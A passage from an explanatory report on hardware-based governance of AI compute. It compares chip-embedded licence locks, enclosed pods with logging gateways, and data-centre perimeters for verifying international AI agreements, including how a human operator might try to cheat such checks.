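A 700-watt chip of 820 square millimetres under two centimetres of copper would be about 42°C hotter than the room, or 62°C in a room at 20°C. A chip of the same size using twice the power would be 84°C hotter than the room. Petrie and colleagues also consider liquid cooling that passes heat through the enclosure wall.

Parts of this design exist. IBM and Private Machines sell enclosures certified to the highest level of FIPS 140-3, an American security standard, but these protect cryptographic processors, which produce far less heat than AI chips. In August 2024 Petrie and colleagues reported that work was under way on a proof of concept built from off-the-shelf parts and costing less than $5,000 per unit. They did not intend it to meet all their security requirements.

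*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares the two hardware designs. Embedded blocks provide redundancy, but no single tamper-proof boundary surrounds them. An enclosed processor is easier to protect physically, but security then depends entirely on that processor. The designs are compatible, and Petrie lists secure enclosures among the defences that could be added to embedded off-switches. The strongest version of the chip-level approach therefore embeds off-switches throughout each chip's circuits and seals the chip in its own case.

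### From the factory to the last owner

A chip may change hands several times between the factory and the data centre. Embedded blocks protect it throughout, because their allowance is zero when the chip leaves the production line. Chips stolen on the way to a server manufacturer will not run. The 2024 FlexHEG design protects the accelerator only after it is sealed in its enclosure with the secure processor. Petrie and colleagues recognise that a thief could steal unrestricted accelerators before then, and suggest pairing the two parts cryptographically so that the accelerator works only with its own secure processor. In his talk *flexHEG*, David "davidad" Dalrymple, a co-author of the interim report, says that future designs could put both on the same piece of silicon.

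Protection in the chip also helps after the sale. If inspectors find that 500 chips are missing from a data centre, the authority can stop renewing their licences, and the chips will stop working once they have used up their allowance, wherever they are. Inspections are still necessary because, until someone notices the loss, a dishonest operator can keep requesting licences for the missing chips and passing those licences to the new owner.

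The check also works the same way in a single server, in one of Nvidia's 72-chip racks and in a Google superpod of 9,600 chips. An operator can rewire a cluster or move half of it to another country without affecting the licences. However, a block that only counts its own operations cannot detect whether its chip is working alone or with 50,000 others.

### Whether chip makers will cooperate

The stronger designs need the cooperation of the companies that design AI chips, because those companies have to fit the embedded blocks into their layouts and sign the firmware. Petrie describes adding circuits from other suppliers as standard practice in chip design, but concedes that thousands of them could complicate the layout and that a faulty block could stop a legitimate customer's chip from working.

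CNAS replies that only a few allied countries would need to coordinate to get these mechanisms into all cutting-edge AI chips, because the supply chain lies within those countries. To win over American chip designers, it proposes that the US Commerce Department offer them better access to export markets in return for specific security features. A company might, for example, gain permission to sell to lower-risk customers in China. This would cost the government little and could be worth a lot to a company that has lost sales because of export controls.

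Recent events in the United States suggest chip makers may cooperate, at least in part. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require makers to track the location of advanced chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports a conflicting account from Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill. He said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could track its chips, though they never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

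On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said that it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying which chips they have and where those chips are. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* says the tool currently covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Nvidia also signalled that it might support government limits on chip exports to US adversaries, which The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes as a notable shift.

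Nvidia announced its measures under heavy political pressure, but none of them includes a way to switch chips off. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) points out that the Chip Security Act would reveal where a smuggled chip was but would not disable it. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require every advanced processor to verify an operating licence before connecting.

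The CNAS argument also leaves out chips designed and made in China, such as Huawei's. A licence requirement that covered only American designs would give some buyers a reason to choose Chinese ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that there is less and less time in which chip manufacturing will be concentrated enough for such rules to work.

### Whether a licence circuit is a back door

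In 2025 China's Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained a back door, a hidden way for outsiders to access or control it. PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor says Nvidia* reports that the company denied that it did. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., followed with a blog post that August, according to GamingOnLinux's *NVIDIA say no to adding backdoors and killswitches in their GPUs* (2025).

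Nvidia's post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* rejects any built-in means of disabling a GPU. Nvidia argues that hackers and hostile states would find and use such a control, and that GPUs are used in MRI scanners and air-traffic radar as well as AI data centres. It cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 with a way for officials to recover the keys. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and Nvidia says the back door undermined users' confidence. Nvidia compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It prefers software tools that customers choose to use and can control.

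Some of this is an objection to secrecy, which the licensing proposals answer well. The owner would know about the licence requirement and could carry the messages to and from the authority, with no remote connection to the chip. CNAS would apply licences mainly to data-centre AI chips, which would leave out many of the devices on Nvidia's list. Davidad usefully distinguishes between reading an owner's data, altering it, and stopping a computation. The hardware should make it impossible for the authority to read or alter the data, and should allow it to stop a computation only under published rules. The hardware should also work in a facility where data can physically enter but not leave.

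Owners would still want to check that the hardware contains nothing else. Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the secure processor's complete design, so that anyone can study it and compare it with scans of randomly selected chips. They also suggest using three processors from different manufacturers and acting on the majority's answer.

Embedded blocks are harder to check because they sit inside an accelerator whose design is a trade secret, and the features that protect them from attackers also make them hard to audit. Petrie proposes auditing the final design and taking apart a sample of finished chips, but a foreign government might not get to see the design, or might not believe that it matched the chips it bought. This was one reason the interim report preferred a separate processor.

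The random numbers could carry stolen data out of a secure facility, because an encrypted secret looks like a random number. Petrie puts the output at about 10 kilobytes, but 10,000 blocks with 16-byte numbers would send out 160 kilobytes at each renewal. That is tiny compared with a model, but more than enough for a strong encryption key, which takes up only 32 bytes. One of Petrie's variants could help by replacing the random number with the block's identity and a counter, so the owner could predict every message and check that it contained nothing else.

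Nvidia's objection about single points of failure is harder to answer. Anyone who steals the signing key can license every chip, and if the authority loses the key or refuses to use it, every chip stops. Petrie suggests secure backups, different keys for different batches of chips, and licences that last for days so that a broken connection does not cause a shutdown.

The licence could also require signatures from several independent parties. If *n* parties hold keys and any *k* of them can approve a licence, a thief needs *k* keys to forge one, and *n* − *k* + 1 parties must refuse before the chips stop. With five parties and three signatures, both numbers are three. If all five must sign, forgery takes five stolen keys, but any one party can shut everything down. The two numbers add up to *n* + 1, so for a given number of parties, more protection against theft means less protection against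 a shutdown.

Petrie and colleagues suggest a further safeguard for owners, a permanent right to return any chip to a basic set of rules, which might only limit how many chips can work together. An authority that abused its power could then no longer shut down a hospital's server or a university's small cluster. But the same right would let anyone with a single chip run whatever fits on it without permission, which would give up the main advantage of licensing every chip rather than only large groups of them.

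## The case for enclosing a whole pod

When a rack of 72 chips runs one large model, each chip holds a slice of the parameters and exchanges partial results with the others. Harack and colleagues point out that a mechanism inside one of those chips might have access to too little of the model, and of the surrounding information, to decide whether a rule applies. They therefore expect that mechanisms for enforcing rules about inference will mostly have to work at the pod level.

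The main argument for enclosing a whole pod is that AI companies already build pods around the operations that governments might want to regulate. For inference, the operation is answering a prompt, so the prompt enters the pod and the answer leaves it. For training, it is a single step of the run. If one copy of the model fits in the pod, a batch of text and the averaged gradients from the other pods enter during that step, and the pod's own gradients leave. Someone with a record of this traffic and a copy of the starting parameters could repeat the step on other hardware and compare the results. The traffic at the edge of a single chip is mostly fragments of layers and partial sums, which mean little without the fragments from all the other chips.

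There is also too much traffic inside a pod to record. The NVLink connections in Nvidia's newest rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, can carry a total of 260 terabytes per second, twice as much as the previous generation, according to VentureBeat. Harack and colleagues consider it impractical to log all the traffic inside a pod, and suggest logging what enters and leaves instead.

### Why look beyond the chip

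Most earlier work on AI verification focused on making chips hard to tamper with and building governance mechanisms into them. Harack and colleagues give two reasons for looking beyond the chip. The first is that a feature inside the chip takes a long time to deploy, because a new generation of chips has to be released and then replace the old one.

The second is trust between states. As with embedded off-switches, a government that buys foreign chips can't easily find out what else is in them. Watching the chips being designed and made would expose secrets that the companies, and perhaps their home governments, want to protect. Taking apart a sample wouldn't show what is in the other chips, because there is no known way to prove that two chips are identical.

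Like FlexHEG's guarantee processor, a separate device at the edge of the pod could be simple enough for both sides to examine. Engineers from rival states could design it together, or pay outsiders to find flaws in it. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) reviews the protected computing features of today's processors and concludes that their biggest problem is that outsiders can't audit the hardware.

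Harack and colleagues think that chip-level mechanisms and devices outside the chip both deserve more work, and that states may well want to combine them. They acknowledge that a mechanism inside the chip may be much harder to tamper with and can closely link checking a rule with enforcing it. A device outside the chip is further from the computation that the rules are about.

### What an enclosed pod would look like

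The published case for pods is short. Harack and colleagues devote three paragraphs to them in a report of more than 160 pages, with further remarks in other chapters, and no full prototype is known. However, they also describe in some detail how to inspect and monitor a data centre, and say that the same concepts apply to enclosures of any size. Applied to a pod, the procedure would go roughly like this:

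1. Inspectors compare the chips, cables and network parts with the design that the operator has declared, and look for undeclared connections or hidden transmitters. They work intensively at the start. Later they return at random, when the other side demands an inspection, or when the operator wants to change the hardware.
2. Sensors monitor the boundary. Harack and colleagues mention ordinary and infrared cameras, acoustic detectors, radar and accelerometers. If each sensor signs its readings with its own key, an intruder has to deceive several of them at once.
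3. The operator leaves at least a few feet of empty space around the pod. This makes it easier to inspect from outside. It also makes it harder for a device in the next rack to pick up the faint signals that working electronics give off.
4. A gateway handles all data entering or leaving. It keeps a full log for the operator and sends the verifier, meaning the regulator or state that wants proof, a stream of cryptographic commitments to what is in the log.
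5. The gateway also checks the pod's operating licence and stops accepting work once the licence runs out.

The first three steps follow the published proposal closely. The fourth is more tentative, because Harack and colleagues say only that governance could "perhaps" run through a gateway. They leave open whether gateways could issue commitments to whole messages and files instead of to every packet, and how large a pod could be before this stopped working. The fifth step is an illustration. Harack and colleagues favour licensing by the pod, but they don't specify in their description of a pod which part would check the licence.

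The inspection in step 1 has to be unusually thorough. If data inside the boundary is unencrypted, one altered component could give an outsider access to much of it. Checking a random sample of parts would catch an operator who had modified hundreds of them, but would probably miss a single planted device.

Sensors carry a risk for the operator too. Harack and colleagues cite evidence that someone who measures a GPU's power use a thousand times a second can extract data from the chip, even when it is running in a protected mode. Measuring total power use over longer periods doesn't carry the same risk. The two sides would therefore have to agree on how often each sensor takes readings and who may see them.

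If the two sides can't agree on one trustworthy gateway, Harack and colleagues suggest installing two or more independently designed systems that compute the same commitments, with only the operator's system keeping the text. The operator, the verifier and a credible third party could each supply one. Any disagreement between the systems would alert everyone, so a dishonest builder would have to corrupt all three to falsify the record unnoticed. However, any one of them could set off a false alarm.

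### One request through the pod

Before a 72-chip pod could run a model to answer an engineer's question, its operator would have to write what Harack and colleagues call an inference plan. The plan would include the model's fingerprint, the hardware to be used, and limits such as forbidden topics or the amount of computation allowed per answer. Evaluators would examine the plan, if necessary on secure machines that keep its details from the verifier. The authority would then issue a licence valid only with that plan. Harack and colleagues expect such licences to be more common and useful for pods than for single chips, but they call the hardware that would enforce them speculative.

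The request might then proceed as follows. The order of events is an illustration, put together from elements in their proposal:

1. The question arrives at the gateway, which confirms that the licence is valid and records the question, the time and a request number.
2. The gateway passes the question to the chips. They work out the answer over NVLink, and nobody records the traffic between them.
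3. The answer leaves through the gateway, which adds it to the record along with the model's fingerprint and the random seed the model used to choose its words. Harack and colleagues call such a record an inference transcript.
4. The gateway attaches a long random number to the transcript and computes a 32-byte fingerprint of the whole. It sends this fingerprint to the verifier.
5. The engineer receives the answer. The operator keeps the transcript and the random number.

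The random number in step 4 prevents the verifier from working out the transcript by guessing. Without it, a verifier who suspected that the engineer had asked one of a few short questions could compute the fingerprint of each likely transcript and look for a match.

The verifier now has a 32-byte fingerprint, which shows that somebody made a request and roughly when, but reveals nothing about the question, the answer or the model's parameters. An army might consider even that too much, and the gateway could hide it by sending one combined fingerprint every hour. Even a million separate fingerprints a day would come to only 32 megabytes.

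None of this hides the user's question from the operator, who has the full transcript. Users who want privacy from the operator need additional protection inside the pod.

Harack and colleagues propose that the verifier pick transcripts at random after the gateway has committed to them. The operator takes the chosen transcripts to a neutral facility that both sides control. Software there checks the transcripts against their fingerprints, then tests them against the plan. It can also rerun the declared model with the same question and random seed to see whether it gives the same answer. The verifier learns only whether the transcripts passed. The operator can't predict which transcripts the verifier will choose, and can't swap them later because the fingerprints wouldn't match.

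How well this works depends on how often the operator breaks the rules. If a fraction *f* of the transcripts break a rule and the verifier checks *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one is about:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

A random check of 3,000 transcripts has a 95% chance of catching an operator who uses a forbidden model for one request in a thousand. If only one request among a million is forbidden, the same check has a 0.3% chance of finding it. Random checks are therefore a good way to detect an operator who routinely runs an unapproved model, but they are likely to miss a single conversation in which somebody designs a weapon. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that a small amount of use could do serious harm, and that preventing it could mean closely examining a large share of all use.

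The alternative is to test every request while the pod is processing it. The tests would have to be fast and use little compute. They would also have to run on the operator's own equipment, where the operator might extract them and learn how to pass them.

### Why it could work with older or untrusted chips

The AI chips inside an enclosed pod need no licence circuit, no secret key and no ability to sign statements. If the operator declares one model and secretly runs another, the gateway still records the real questions and answers, and a rerun of the declared model will produce different answers. The verifier must trust the gateway, the enclosure and the machines that do the rerun, but not the chips that did the original work. The pod could therefore contain GPUs that predate any governance feature, or chips from a country whose designs the verifier distrusts.

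Harack and colleagues credit this idea to the first FlexHEG report by Petrie and colleagues, which applied it to single accelerators. Petrie and Aarne develop it into an "interlock" design, in which the guarantee processor sits directly in the data path to and from each accelerator. It could replace the accelerator's network card, and they think a third party might be able to build it without the chip maker's help. Untrusted chips can therefore be used because the trusted part is outside the chip, which isn't unique to pods. The added benefit of enclosing a pod is that one gateway can cover 72 chips and record an exchange complete enough to rerun.

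Rerunning a computation exactly is hard because chips that work in parallel can add numbers in a slightly different order each time, and the rounding differences may eventually change a word in the answer. Harack and colleagues think exact repetition should be possible, but only with effort. If the verifier tolerates small discrepancies instead, a dishonest operator might hide data in them and smuggle it out of the pod.

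The chips might also do undeclared work when they would otherwise be idle. A record of what crosses the boundary would not directly show this work until its results left. Harack and colleagues suggest a partial remedy: sending the hardware unannounced puzzles that it can answer quickly only if the declared model is already in memory. Loading a large model takes at least several seconds, so a late answer would be suspicious. A quick answer would show that the declared model was in memory, but not that the chips were doing nothing else.

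Using ordinary chips is a bigger problem for licensing, because an owner who gets round a licence check in the gateway has 72 working chips. Harack and colleagues concede in a footnote that simple licence locks on pods or racks "might be easy to retool", whereas a lock inside the chip could be extremely difficult to get round. This is hard to reconcile with their view that pods are the better size for licensing. Their argument is more convincing for verification, which needs only tamper evidence. The pod would also need locks in the chips themselves, or a tamper response that disables the chips, to enforce a licence against an owner who no longer cares about being found out.

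### Rack-level protection in computer security

Computer-security researchers have built parts of such a pod to protect a cloud customer's data from the company that owns the machines. Their engineering overlaps with what licensing needs because the owner of the hardware is a possible attacker in both cases.

The best-known early design is HETEE. The 2024 survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* describes it as working without any change to the chips. HETEE lets the servers in a rack share a pool of accelerators, which can switch between confidential and ordinary work. A small security controller isolates the confidential tasks. HETEE's designers also proposed putting the protected machines inside a physically hardened case.

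*Enabling Privacy-Preserving, Compute- and Data-Intensive Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment* (2019) describes a prototype with four Nvidia Tesla M40 GPUs. The controller, a programmable chip with two small processor cores running at 600 megahertz, verified and decrypted each task before the GPUs received it. The GPU driver was also meant to run under the controller's protection, but the researchers couldn't find a version of Nvidia's driver that worked on the controller. They ran it on the ordinary host computer instead, so the prototype sent decrypted data back to the machine that the design was supposed to guard against.

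In *Confidential Computing with Heterogeneous Devices at Cloud-Scale*, Dhar, Sridhara and colleagues criticise HETEE for passing all data through its controller, which more than doubled the running time of one image-recognition program, and for letting only one customer at a time use a protected machine. They also consider the hardened case impractical for a data centre that many customers share.

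Their own design, from Huawei's Zurich laboratory and ETH Zürich, also places a security controller in front of accelerators that lack built-in protection. Newer chips that have it communicate directly with one another, and only traffic to and from the unprotected ones passes through the controller. The researchers measured an average slowdown of 1.5% to 5% on AI, database and file-storage tasks. They estimate that one controller could serve up to 2,236 accelerators running an image-recognition model, or about 31 racks of 72. Large language models may place very different demands on the controller.

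The controller's small size also supports the argument for simple hardware at the edge. It takes up 0.46 square millimetres in a layout for 28-nanometre manufacturing, a process many generations old. A large AI chip of around 820 square millimetres has nearly 1,800 times that area. A design this small is easier for both sides to study, but checking a finished copy may still be difficult. Harack and colleagues are confident only that inspectors can reliably image single-layer chips with much larger features.

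Dhar and colleagues still put the unprotected accelerators inside a secure physical perimeter, because someone with access to the rack could otherwise run a cable directly between two of them and bypass the controller. Their analysis excludes several other threats, including information leaks through side channels and malicious circuits hidden in the hardware.

Both designs treat the customer's program as trustworthy and try to protect it from the owner of the hardware. But if an AI company trains a forbidden model in its own data centre, it is both owner and customer, and the verifier needs to check its program. A controller for governance would have to make that check possible, which neither design attempts. The experiments show that a small controller can guard unmodified accelerators with a modest loss of speed, but they don't test whether it can produce a record that a rival state would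 accept.

### Rack-scale confidential computing in 2026

The nearest commercial product, Nvidia's confidential computing for the whole Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, takes a different approach. Nvidia announced it in January 2026, and CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reported that partners would begin offering the new hardware in the second half of the year. Confidential computing keeps a customer's program and data in a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine that the hardware isolates from everyone else, including the operator. This environment can also attest to the software it started with.

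Gloria Z wrote in June 2026 that protection for GPUs was less mature than for ordinary processors, and that frontier models were too large for a single trusted execution environment. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the company's new rack as one security domain covering 72 GPUs, 36 ordinary processors and the connections between them. Nvidia calls it the first rack-scale trusted execution environment. It also says its confidential computing can run at up to 98% of normal speed, which is the seller's best-case figure.

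The rack also contains a commercial component similar to the pod gateway. BlueField-4 is a processor that handles networking, storage and security, leaving the GPUs free to run models (StorageReview, 2026). Its security system, ASTRA, gives an operator a single point from which to set up and isolate large AI systems. A regulator might one day require a component in this position to check licences or issue commitments. But Nvidia designed BlueField-4, so a foreign government would have much the same reasons to distrust it as to distrust the GPUs.

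Nvidia's rack is therefore "rack-scale" in a different sense from the pod that Harack and colleagues propose. Nvidia's protection comes from keys and circuits in the chips, which together form one domain. The gateway proposal treats the chips as untrustworthy and relies on the boundary around them. A verifier could use both, comparing the attestations from inside the rack with the records at its edge. To cheat, an operator would have to falsify both consistently.

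The main weakness of relying on the chips alone is physical attack. Harack and colleagues note that Nvidia did not intend confidential computing on its Hopper chips, which include the H100, to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. Cloud customers can often accept this, because they mainly fear hackers and prying employees, and a cloud company caught opening its racks to steal data would lose its business. A state suspected of breaking a treaty, however, can give its engineers months alone with the machine. The Rubin rack's larger security domain doesn't by itself make its chips harder to open, so a treaty would still need a physical enclosure and someone to watch it.

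Attestation also cannot establish whether the rules allow a program, only that a rack started it. A program that trains a forbidden model would produce an equally valid attestation, so someone still has to examine the program and make that judgment.

Commercial demand could nevertheless make parts of the pod cheaper to develop. Gloria Z points to private AI services from Apple, Google and WhatsApp that already use trusted execution environments, and argues that governments could build verification on technology that companies have their own reasons to improve. The same progress helps the chip-level approach. Enclosing the whole pod has an advantage because the fast links between chips stay inside the enclosure and don't need encryption. If chips can protect that traffic themselves with an overhead of around 2%, this advantage largely disappears, and sealing each of the 72 chips separately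 becomes more practical.

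## The case for several boundaries, up to the whole data centre

A designer can combine several boundaries. A chip with its own lock can sit in a monitored pod, and the pod can stand in a guarded building with a recorder on every outside connection. Harack and colleagues think states that make detailed agreements about AI may well want both chip-sized and building-sized enclosures. One reason they give is that an operator making overlapping claims about its chips, pods and data centre has much more to falsify.

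Suppose an operator secretly uses eight of the chips in a 72-chip pod to run a forbidden model. To hide this, the operator would have to make the chips' attestations name the declared program, keep the forbidden prompts and answers out of the records of both the pod gateway and a second gateway at the edge of the building, and make the power meters show no more electricity than the declared work needs. If each device signs its records with its own key, an attacker who steals one key can falsify only that device's records, which will not match the others.

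Harack and colleagues illustrate the benefit with two mechanisms. A cheat has a 20% chance of getting past one and a 5% chance of getting past the other. If the two are independent, the chance of getting past both is 0.2 × 0.05, or 1%. But suppose there is a 3% chance that both contain the same flaw, such as a bug in shared software. If the overall chance of getting past each mechanism stays the same, the chance of getting past both rises to about 3.4%. Adding more mechanisms with that flaw could not bring it below 3%.

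### Why the building is worth guarding

The best argument for treating the whole data centre as a boundary is that it controls who can touch the hardware. Harack and colleagues warn that unrestricted physical access by a great power undermines every form of hardware governance. On its own, a sealed chip or pod has to withstand an attacker who may have months alone with it. Guards, cameras and inspectors can deny the attacker that time, which makes every seal inside the building more useful.

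Inspectors also have decades of experience inspecting buildings for nuclear arms control. AI hardware suits this kind of inspection because an inspector who walks past a rack learns little about the model running on it. Harack and colleagues therefore advise states to keep AI data centres away from weapons and other equipment that an inspector must not see.

Another advantage is that little data crosses the boundary compared with what moves inside it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) estimates that 100,000 GPUs answering customers' questions would send out about 40 gigabytes per second. The NVLink connections inside a single Vera Rubin rack can carry 6,500 times as much. A recorder far too slow for the traffic inside one rack could therefore keep up with the outgoing traffic of well over a thousand racks.

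### Four kinds of digital perimeter

A digital perimeter is a boundary that data cannot cross unnoticed. Inspectors first have to check the hardware inside for hidden transmitters, and guards have to control who enters and what they carry. Harack and colleagues describe four versions:

- **Air gap.** The data centre has no outside connection at all. Couriers deliver encrypted files and bring the keys separately, and the sender can prepare a key so that only one particular machine can use it. Cutting cables is easy, but blocking every radio signal and sound is much harder. It is also unclear how the other side could monitor such a site, since its monitoring equipment would have to send reports out.
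- **Network verification.** Special hardware records all traffic at the edge of the building and, if the parties wish, at the edge of each pod. A message from a pod to the outside world then leaves at least two records, made by gateways with separate keys.
- **Enforced encryption.** The gateway encrypts everything that leaves with two keys, one from the operator and one from the verifier. Neither side can read the output alone, so a stolen copy is useless.
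- **Network verification with enforced encryption.** The gateway records the traffic and encrypts it too. The records make secret copying difficult, and the encryption protects the data if someone manages it anyway.

Enforced encryption can work much like a licence. A developer could spend months training a model and then be unable to use it anywhere else until the verifier had checked it and released its key. This gives the developer a strong reason to cooperate. Enforced encryption works less well for a chat service, because the answers have to reach users in readable form. The gateway would have to distinguish answers from pieces of the model, and an operator could try to disguise pieces of the model as answers.

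### Fingerprinting everything that crosses

Cankaya and colleagues provide the most detailed design for network verification. Their device sits inside the data centre, between the internal network and the machine that handles encryption for the outside world, so it sees the traffic in readable form. An outgoing answer would pass through it as follows:

1. A component called a warden rewrites the parts of each packet's header in which the operator could hide a message, such as port numbers. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that the gaps between them can't serve as a code.
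2. A second processor computes a fingerprint of the contents of a group of packets.
3. The fingerprint travels to the verifier over its own optical fibre, and both sides note the time it arrived. The operator keeps the contents.
4. The verifier later picks some of the fingerprints. For each one, the operator sends the matching prompts and answers to a secure facility, which reruns the model and checks that the result gives the same fingerprint.

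Incoming traffic goes through the same two kinds of processing.

The warden needs no processor that both sides trust. Passive splitters divide the light in the fibres, so each side receives its own copy of what the other side's equipment sends. The operator can then confirm that the verifier gets only fingerprints, and the verifier can confirm that nobody has altered them. The warden also needs random numbers, which either side could rig if it supplied them alone. Each side therefore commits to a number before either reveals theirs, and the warden combines the two.

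The estimate of 40 gigabytes per second assumes that each GPU produces 2,000 tokens per second and that every token travels in its own 200-byte message. This traffic would fill at least four of the 100-gigabit links common at the edge of a data centre. With one fingerprint per token, each year the verifier would store 200 petabytes of fingerprints and the operator 1,260 petabytes of message contents. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the operator's hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. Grouping many tokens under one fingerprint would greatly reduce the verifier's storage, and sending several tokens in each message would greatly reduce the operator's. Grouping would also protect the operator, because a verifier could identify a token that has its own fingerprint by fingerprinting all 200,000 or so possible tokens.

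Nobody has built the device. Cankaya and colleagues' Python simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, roughly 8,000 times too slow for the cluster in their example. The gap is less serious than it looks, since other researchers have built wardens for 100-gigabit links and the German stock exchange uses similar programmable network taps to timestamp trades. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. That wouldn't cover the cost of securing the building, which they assume is already secure.

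Even a working device would leave a serious leak in the answers. An operator could hide about 0.1 bits per token in the small differences that a verifier tolerates between an answer and its rerun. For 200,000 GPUs at full capacity, with the operator controlling every answer, this adds up to 40 megabits per second, enough to send Mistral's 610 GB file for Large 4 out of the building in about a day and a half. Exactly repeatable answers would close most of this leak. Cankaya and colleagues report that DeepSeek has published software that provides them for a large commercial model, supposedly with little loss of speed.

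Smaller leaks would remain. An operator could send out about a kilobit a day by faking hardware failures and encoding data in the moment each answer breaks off. That is too little to steal a model but enough to send a password that a hidden program has cracked. The device makes it hard to get the results of hidden work out, but does not prevent the work itself.

The design also makes a pod boundary harder to distinguish from a building boundary. At the largest sites, Cankaya and colleagues expect engineers to divide the warden's work among many machines, perhaps one for each pod of several thousand chips. The building's perimeter might then consist largely of pod gateways behind a shared wall.

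### Six layers of evidence

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, go beyond physical boundaries and include the people who work inside them. Their working paper for RAND, an American research organisation, draws on 18 expert interviews but had not gone through formal peer review. It covers activities that use thousands of AI chips for months, and sets out six layers:

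| Layer | How it could reveal cheating | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip signs records of what it ran | Hard to secure, and flawed chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data that chips exchange | The most thorough version needs redesigned hardware next to the chips |
| Analogue sensors | Meters show whether power use, for example, fits the declared work | Measurements are imprecise, and analysing them takes trusted machines |
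| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors notice inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather evidence, with or without the operator's cooperation | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

A verifier has to establish whether the declared work took place as described, whether it followed the rules, whether the declared data centres did anything else, and whether any undeclared ones exist. Baker and colleagues design each layer so that it could eventually answer all four questions by itself. They point out that a verification system is only as strong as its weakest answer. Suppose the chance of catching forbidden work is 99% in a declared data centre and 30% in a hidden one. A cheat would build the hidden one, so adding another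 gateway at the declared site would not help.

To deal with hidden data centres, Baker and colleagues propose tracing random samples of chips from the factory until their destruction. They also suggest tamper-proof chips or servers that block forbidden work. A perimeter round a known building therefore depends on either good records of where chips go or restrictions built into the hardware.

The layers that rely on people could be ready first, because whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work need little or no new technology. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round the chip features, taps and sensors until these have been developed and tested much further. A large AI project involves many potential witnesses. Meta's paper on its Llama 3 models, for example, lists 529 contributors. But a state could limit a secret project to a few carefully vetted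 people, and it would need fewer if AI systems did more of the engineering.

The size of the boundary also affects how precise the technical layers can be. Fitting a sensor to every chip would take millions of devices. Fitting one to each rack would take far fewer, but more undeclared work could go undetected within the margin of error.

### A data centre in a shipping container

Harack and colleagues suggest that armed forces use a shipping container, which is larger than a pod but smaller than a building. The container, its pods, its chips and its sensors could hold separate keys and keep reporting after the owner moved the container to its secret location. The reports would travel through the owner's network, which would hide where they came from. If contact stopped for longer than an agreed number of seconds, the owner would have to bring the container back for another inspection.

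The sensors might still reveal where the containers are. A verifier could set off an electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake and note exactly when each container's sensors registered it. A few such events in different places would be enough to locate every container. Harack and colleagues suggest shielding, less precise sensors, and analysing the readings only with software that the owner has examined.

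Repairs are another problem, because technicians can open the container only at the inspection facility. Meta's Llama 3 training had about one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, according to Cankaya and colleagues. At that rate, a container with 72 chips would have a failure about every 29 days. Not every failure permanently disables a chip, but the owner would need spare capacity or would have to send the container back regularly.

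Armed forces may also refuse to have every byte recorded, even as fingerprints. Harack and colleagues suggest a more limited agreement in which containers may only run models, and all major training happens in large data centres at known locations. A state that broke the agreement would expose its training sites to attack but would probably keep many of its containers. Its rival would then have less to gain from striking first. The agreement would make sense only if both sides believed that training new models, not running existing ones, could shift the balance of power.

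### Where walls and layers fall short

A perimeter cannot control a chip that has left the building. Harack and colleagues mention hardware that stops working when someone removes it from its expected configuration, and compare it to the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. That mechanism has to be in the chip or pod, so a boundary around the building cannot replace the smaller ones if the aim is licensing. It also cannot constrain a government that abandons a treaty, because the building will usually be on that government's territory and its guards can expel the inspectors.

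Harack and colleagues also caution that inspecting all the data that crosses a perimeter doesn't reveal its full meaning. An operator might hide information in the last digits of numbers, where it would pass for noise. Records from inside the building can help. Chip attestations could show which program produced the data, and Cankaya and colleagues suggest additional taps on the internal network to capture the values that chips exchange as they compute.

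However, combining layers can create new weaknesses. The verification facility needs the encryption key to match fingerprints of encrypted traffic with the traffic's contents. If a chip encrypted traffic with its permanent identity key, the operator would have to reveal the secret on which the chip's security depends. Harack and colleagues propose using a separate temporary key for each job.

More layers also mean more false alarms and more stoppages. If the chip, the pod and the building each required a valid licence, and each check wrongly failed 1% of the time, an honest operator would be shut out about 3% of the time. Designers could avoid the extra stoppages by letting only one layer stop the hardware and having the others report what they observe. But an owner who no longer cared about being caught would then need to defeat only that one layer.

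The risk of a shared flaw is harder to remove. Even if different suppliers build the layers, they may buy the same components or copy the same software. Evidence from people is valuable because it doesn't share the technical flaws of chips and gateways. Baker and colleagues note that defeating the technical layers would require staff to find a weakness, tamper with chips or slip an altered design into a factory, and any of them might reveal the effort.

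## Governing a computation that spans many chips

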